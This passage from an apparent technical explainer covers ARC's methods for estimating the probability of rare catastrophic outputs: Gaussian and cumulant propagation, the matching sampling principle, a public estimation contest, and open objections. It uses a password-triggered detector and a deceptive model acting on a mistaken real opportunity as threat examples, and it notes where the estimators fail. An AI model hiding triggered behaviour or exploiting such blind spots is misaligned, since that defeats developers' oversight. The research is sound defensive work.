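GLD, QLD and GA-AMLS don't examine the weights of the earlier layers, so they miss any mechanism that stays inactive on every sampled prompt, such as the password detector. Calculating how each layer transforms the distribution of prompts could in principle account for the password's probability without running the model on the password.

ARC set out layer-by-layer activation modelling in *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*. The method treats the model and the test for dangerous behaviour as one long network, whose final output is 1 if the behaviour occurs and 0 otherwise. The researcher chooses a family of distributions for each layer and a rule for computing each layer's distribution from the previous layer's. Applying the rule from the first layer to the last gives a probability that the output is 1. The exact distribution soon becomes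 too complicated to write down, so the rule has to approximate it at each step.

### A Gaussian at every layer

ARC's first method, covariance propagation, models the activations of every layer with a multivariate Gaussian. It calculates the mean and covariance of a layer's output, assuming that the input is Gaussian, and gives the next Gaussian the same mean and covariance. Among all Gaussians, this one best approximates the output's distribution, as measured by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence.

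Multiplying by a matrix W causes no error, because it turns a Gaussian with mean μ and covariance Σ into one with mean Wμ and covariance WΣWᵀ. The errors come from nonlinear steps such as the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0 and leaves positive ones unchanged.

Take two neurons whose inputs z₁ and z₂ are standard normal with correlation ρ = 0.6. After the ReLU, each has mean 1/√(2π) and mean square 1/2, and the mean of their product is

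[√(1 − ρ²) + ρ(π − arccos ρ)] / 2π = 0.339.

Subtracting the squared mean from the last two figures gives the variance and covariance:

| | Before the ReLU | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of each neuron | 0 | 0.399 |
| Variance of each neuron | 1 | 0.341 |
| Covariance | 0.6 | 0.180 |

Suppose the next layer adds the two neurons together. The sum has a mean of exactly 0.798 and a standard deviation of exactly 1.02. If the rare event is a sum above 5, the threshold is 4.12 standard deviations above the mean, and the Gaussian estimate of its probability is 1.9 × 10⁻⁵. The true probability is about 0.0026, because the sum exceeds 5 essentially whenever z₁ + z₂ does, and z₁ + z₂ has a standard deviation of 1.79. The estimate is therefore about 140 times too low after a single ReLU. The ReLU removes the left half of each distribution and keeps the whole right tail, and a mean and a covariance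 can't represent that asymmetry.

ARC also suggests using the method for adversarial training against whole distributions instead of individual prompts. One could search for the input Gaussian that maximises the estimated probability of catastrophe, then train the model to lower that probability.

### Independent linear features

A Gaussian can severely underestimate the probability of a rare event, as the password example shows. Suppose a neuron counts how many of the four password tokens are in place and fires if the count exceeds 3.5. Each token is independently correct with probability 0.01, so the count has mean 0.04 and standard deviation about 0.2. A Gaussian with the same mean and standard deviation exceeds 3.5 with probability below 10⁻⁶⁷, whereas the true probability is 10⁻⁸.

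ARC's second scheme could get this right. It describes a layer's activation as a weighted sum of fixed vectors, called features:

activation = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₘvₘ,

where each strength aⱼ is drawn independently from its own distribution, which needn't be Gaussian. If four of the features stand for the four correct tokens, each active with probability 0.01, the model of the layer gives the password exactly 10⁻⁸.

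The right features are hard to find. Interpretability researchers usually look for them with sparse autoencoders, which learn to reconstruct sampled activations from a few features at a time, but a sample without any catastrophic input may not reveal the features that matter for catastrophe. ARC instead derives each layer's features from the previous layer's by minimising a bound on the KL divergence, and it can calculate this bound without samples.

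Even so, KL divergence is an average, and rare events hardly affect it. If the true probability of an event is 10⁻⁸ and the fitted model gives it 10⁻¹², this 10,000-fold error adds less than 10⁻⁷ to the divergence. The fitted features will therefore tend to describe typical behaviour. ARC's example of a feature that the fit could miss is "lethality", which might reveal a lot about catastrophes but almost nothing about ordinary inputs. ARC lists finding a better loss function as a major open question, and when it published the two schemes in 2024, it had not yet beaten importance sampling in experiments.

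### What the layers forget

ARC considers the layer-by-layer framework fundamentally flawed, for two reasons. The first is that it doesn't keep track of how the network computed each activation. Suppose the first layer computes a complicated yes-or-no function h(x) and passes on both x and h(x). The second layer computes h(x) again and outputs 1 if the two results agree. They always agree, so the output is always 1. But if h is too complicated for the activation model to capture, the model treats the first result as a coin flip unrelated to x and the second as another independent coin flip, so it estimates the probability of a 1 as 0.5. If there were 20 such functions and the network output 1 only when all 20 pairs agreed, the estimate would be about one in a million, even though the output would still always be 1.

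The method generally makes a new approximation at each layer and assumes that the errors are unrelated. ARC's remedy is to model all the layers together, so that the estimator can detect when two layers do the same computation.

That leads to the other flaw, the conflict over impossible activations described earlier. Allowing them can make an estimator predict failures that never happen, but forbidding them rules out some sensible estimates. ARC tentatively suggests giving up on a full distribution. An estimator could keep only summary quantities, such as means and covariances, even if no distribution has exactly those values, as long as it has found no particular contradiction between them.

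### Cumulants in wide random networks

This approach has had its clearest success so far on much simpler networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wilson Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studies multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which alternate matrix multiplications with a function such as the ReLU and have no attention. (Gabriel Wu, who developed QLD with Hilton, is a different person.) The weights are random, the inputs are standard Gaussian vectors, and the task is to estimate the average output of a particular network from its weights, without running it.

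They extend covariance propagation with cumulants, a series of quantities that describe a distribution in increasing detail. The first-order cumulants are the means and the second-order ones are the covariances. The third and higher orders are 0 for a Gaussian, so they measure departures from one. In the ReLU example, the sum has a third cumulant of 1.66, which corresponds to a skewness of 1.56. The first correction to the Gaussian tail, x standard deviations above the mean, is

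skewness × (x² − 1) × φ(x) / 6,

where φ is the normal density. It raises the estimate from 1.9 × 10⁻⁵ to 3.6 × 10⁻⁴. That is still seven times too low, but it removes most of the error.

Cumulant propagation keeps all cumulants up to some order K:

1. Start with the input's cumulants, which for a standard Gaussian are 1 for each variance and 0 for everything else.
2. At a matrix multiplication, update the cumulants exactly. Those of order k transform by k copies of the weight matrix.
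3. At a ReLU, replace the function with a polynomial that approximates it well for inputs with the neuron's current mean and variance. Calculate the new cumulants from the polynomial's coefficients and the old cumulants, dropping the smallest terms.
4. At the last layer, report the means.

Dropping terms is safe only if they are small. The covariance of two different neurons in a random network of width n is typically about 1/√n, so its higher powers quickly become negligible. But a neuron's covariance with itself is its variance, which doesn't shrink as the network gets wider. Wu and colleagues therefore separately handle terms that involve the same neuron more than once. When they removed this adjustment and a related one, the error no longer fell as the network got wider.

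With both adjustments, the mean squared error falls as 1/nᴷ. For a fixed number of layers and a sufficiently small target error, the best of these algorithms provably needs less computation than sampling by a factor of n. The proof covers polynomial activation functions, but the experiments use ReLUs. For networks of width 256, the best versions were about 1,000 times more efficient than sampling when there were 2 hidden layers and 10 to 100 times more efficient when there were 4. With 8 hidden layers, the fourth-order version was worse than sampling. These comparisons count arithmetic operations. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* adds that the algorithms often run slower than sampling, because nobody has seriously optimised the code.

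For rare events, Wu and colleagues replaced the last ReLU with a test of whether its input exceeds 3, so the average output became a probability. Third-order propagation used about as much computation as 5,695 samples. At probabilities near 1.8 × 10⁻⁶, its relative error was under 30%. Naive sampling with 5,695 samples would have an error of about 1,000%, and would need more than six million samples to match propagation. Propagation continued to beat every baseline down to probabilities of nearly 10⁻⁸.

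These results depend on the random weights. In a wide random network, each neuron adds up hundreds of small, almost unrelated contributions, so its input is close to Gaussian and a few low-order corrections are enough. Training can produce a neuron like the password detector, which depends on four particular tokens. ARC accepts that in trained networks specific high-order cumulants can become much more important. There are far too many to track them all, because even the third-order cumulants of a layer of width 256 have about 17 million entries, counting repeats. ARC hopes to choose which ones to keep by using some "advice" that is updated at every training step.

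The Gaussian input matters because it gives the calculation an exact starting point. The benchmark's prompts would allow something similar, since their tokens are independent and have known probabilities. Real user prompts would not, because their distribution is known only through samples, a case Wu and colleagues list as an open problem.

The estimates are differentiable, so a network can also train on them directly. Wu and colleagues used this method to train a random network of width 8 to imitate one of width 16. It worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training. The long-term hope is to train a model to avoid a dangerous event that appears in no training sample.

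### The matching sampling principle

ARC's reason for expecting such methods to extend beyond random networks is a conjecture called the matching sampling principle. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) contains the full statement. For any type of network M, there should be an estimator that works for every setting of the weights, if someone supplies a suitable explanation no longer than roughly the weights themselves. For any tolerance ε, the estimator has to satisfy three conditions:

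- Its running time is at most proportional to that of 1/ε² runs of the network.
- Its squared error is at most ε² times the variance of the network's output, which is the expected squared error of averaging 1/ε² samples.
- It is mechanistic, meaning that it deduces the answer from the network's structure.

As the task stands, the explanation could simply contain the answer. ARC's final version therefore splits the input into two parts and draws one at random as a "context". The task is then to find the average output given that context. An explanation of limited length can't list the answers for every context.

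"Mechanistic" has no formal definition, but ARC illustrates it with an estimator whose explanation suggests an average output of 0. The estimator then checks 100 of the 2ⁿ possible inputs, and the output is 1 each time. A sampling method would estimate an average of 1, but a mechanistic one should give 100/2ⁿ, because it has no explanation for why the other inputs would behave like those it checked.

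The intuition behind the principle is that if the average differs from a naive estimate by more than chance allows, something in the network must cause the difference, and that cause can be explained. Any remaining irregularity is random, and the estimator can check it case by case as well as sampling can. This argument only makes the principle plausible, and ARC's *AlgZoo* describes it as a conjecture. The evidence comes from special cases such as wide random MLPs and intersections of randomly chosen half-spaces. The acceptance region is also an intersection of half-spaces, but these result from training.

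Matching naive sampling would be of little use for rare events. If an event has probability p, the variance is about p, so the principle allows a squared error of ε²p. An estimate of 0 has a squared error of p², which is within this limit whenever p is below about ε². With 65,536 samples, an estimate of 0 is therefore within the limit for every target token in the benchmark.

The principle becomes more demanding when applied to a better sampler. An importance-sampling procedure can be treated as a new function that takes the procedure's random choices as input and has the same average, p. The principle then requires an estimator at least as accurate as that procedure in the same time. ARC's researchers think this argument works except for a technical gap. If it does work, a mechanistic estimator should be able to match ITGIS or MHIS wherever they succeed. For events that no sampler can find,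 an answer of 0 still satisfies the principle, and ARC can only hope that methods good enough to match sampling everywhere will do much better on trained networks.

### The estimation contest

In 2026 ARC and the competition platform AIcrowd invited the public to improve on cumulant propagation for random MLPs. Contestants could use any method, including sampling, within a fixed budget of arithmetic operations. In *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, ARC said it strongly expected the best possible algorithms to avoid sampling altogether.

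The first phase used networks with width 256 and 32 layers, and the best methods tended to be variations of sampling, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*. The organisers then switched to networks with width 1,024 and 16 layers, partly to make cumulant methods more competitive. Submissions for the second phase closed on 17 October 2026.

One entrant, Henry (2026), investigated why propagation becomes inaccurate in deep networks. In *Stabilizing Cumulant Propagation at Depth 32*, he found that second-order propagation had 39 times the mean squared error of his own sampling method. Most of this error built up across layers. Given the true mean and covariance of its input, the step at layer 32 was more accurate than the sampling method's final answer, but the full chain of steps had 52 times the error of that single step. Replacing the mean with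 its true value at every layer removed almost all the error. Replacing the covariance with its true value made the result worse, because errors in the covariance had been partly cancelling errors in the mean. Corrections fitted to the chain's own behaviour reduced the error about eightfold, though sampling was still much more accurate.

Higher orders didn't solve the problem. Henry's *A technique census of Phase 1* (2026) cites another entrant's finding that the gain from third-order propagation fell from a factor of 46 at 4 layers to 1.3 at 32. Henry's August update of the census describes a team's improved method, which keeps a compressed summary of the fourth-order cumulants. Its error was 77% lower than that of third-order propagation, but still about eight times the error from running the network on a carefully spaced set of inputs. The same team had more success using propagation to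 correct a sampling estimate, which lowered the estimate's error by about 18%.

The contest is a hard test for mechanistic methods because the task is to estimate average outputs, which sampling does well. Henry argues that the case for propagation depends on settings where sampling is unreliable, such as rare events. But accumulated errors also matter more for rare events, because when a threshold is far from the mean, a small shift in it changes the Gaussian tail probability by a large factor.

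### Whether good estimates are possible at all

A more basic objection is that good low-probability estimation may be impossible. ARC concedes that accurately estimating the average output of an arbitrary efficient program is at least NP-hard, so probably no fast method always works. A network could behave dangerously exactly when its input solves some hard logical puzzle. Estimating the probability of danger would then require estimating how many solutions the puzzle has, and it could be infeasible even to find out whether it has any.

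ARC replies in *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* that an estimate can be good enough without being accurate. For a puzzle chosen at random, the average number of solutions over all such puzzles is a reasonable basis for an estimate. If the puzzle has a visible peculiarity, the estimator should account for it. For example, suppose a formula has 100 clauses of the kind described earlier, and one variable satisfies 20 of them when true and none when false. Averaging over the two values of that variable raises the estimate about sevenfold.

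If training selected the puzzle because it has many solutions, treating it as random would give a terrible estimate. But whatever made that selection possible was available during training, so ARC wants to build the estimate alongside the model, starting from random weights and revising it at every training step. In *Competing with sampling*, ARC conjectures that the explanation can be found in roughly the time spent on training, or less. That would roughly double the cost of a model, which ARC considers a small expense for avoiding a catastrophe.

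ARC also doesn't need precise values to tell a deceptive model from a harmless one. A catastrophic action is so complex that a harmless model would almost never produce it by accident, whereas a deceptive model that occasionally mistakes a test for a real opportunity would produce it far more often. The estimator only has to detect that some conditions would lead the model to act deliberately.

This answer is coherent, but it narrows the claim considerably, to developers who can observe the whole training run. An outside auditor with only the finished weights may have no way to learn how they were selected, and Wu and colleagues expect that analysing networks chosen by an adversary will require access to the selection process. Even for the developer, extending the approach from random to trained networks is still a research plan.

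### Long answers

Another objection is that some behaviour takes many tokens to carry out. The model runs once per token, and each run depends on the tokens before it. When a 32-layer model writes a 1,000-token answer, the longest chain of computation has 32,000 layers, plus those of any detector that reads the answer. Wu and colleagues conjecture that for random MLPs with L hidden layers of width n, the error grows at most in proportion to (L/n)ᴷ. With L = 32,000 and n = 4,096, L/n is about 8, so raising K would make this bound worse.

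Text generation also has two features that random MLPs lack. A tiny change in the logits can change which token is chosen, and with it the rest of the answer. The model also uses the same weights for every token, so it may compute the same fact many times. A layer-by-layer method would treat those results as unrelated, just as it did with the two copies of h(x). ARC's researchers expect random recurrent networks, which also reuse their weights at every step, to be much harder than random MLPs.

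Formally, a model writing 1,000 tokens, followed by a detector, is still one large network with a yes-or-no output, so the definition of the problem doesn't change. Sampling takes longer because each sample now requires 1,000 runs of the model, but under the matching sampling principle, the estimator gets the same additional time. However, it is an open problem, even for random MLPs, whether any mechanistic method can match sampling as depth grows without limit.

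A practical compromise is to sample unfinished answers, treat each one as a prompt, and estimate probabilities only for the next token. If one recognisable token marks the start of the dangerous behaviour, adding up its probabilities over all positions gives an upper limit on the chance that it appears in an answer. Estimating only the next token keeps the chain short, but the estimate then covers only the kinds of unfinished answer that sampling produces. If the dangerous behaviour begins with an unusual first paragraph, the sample will miss it, just as it misses a rare prompt.
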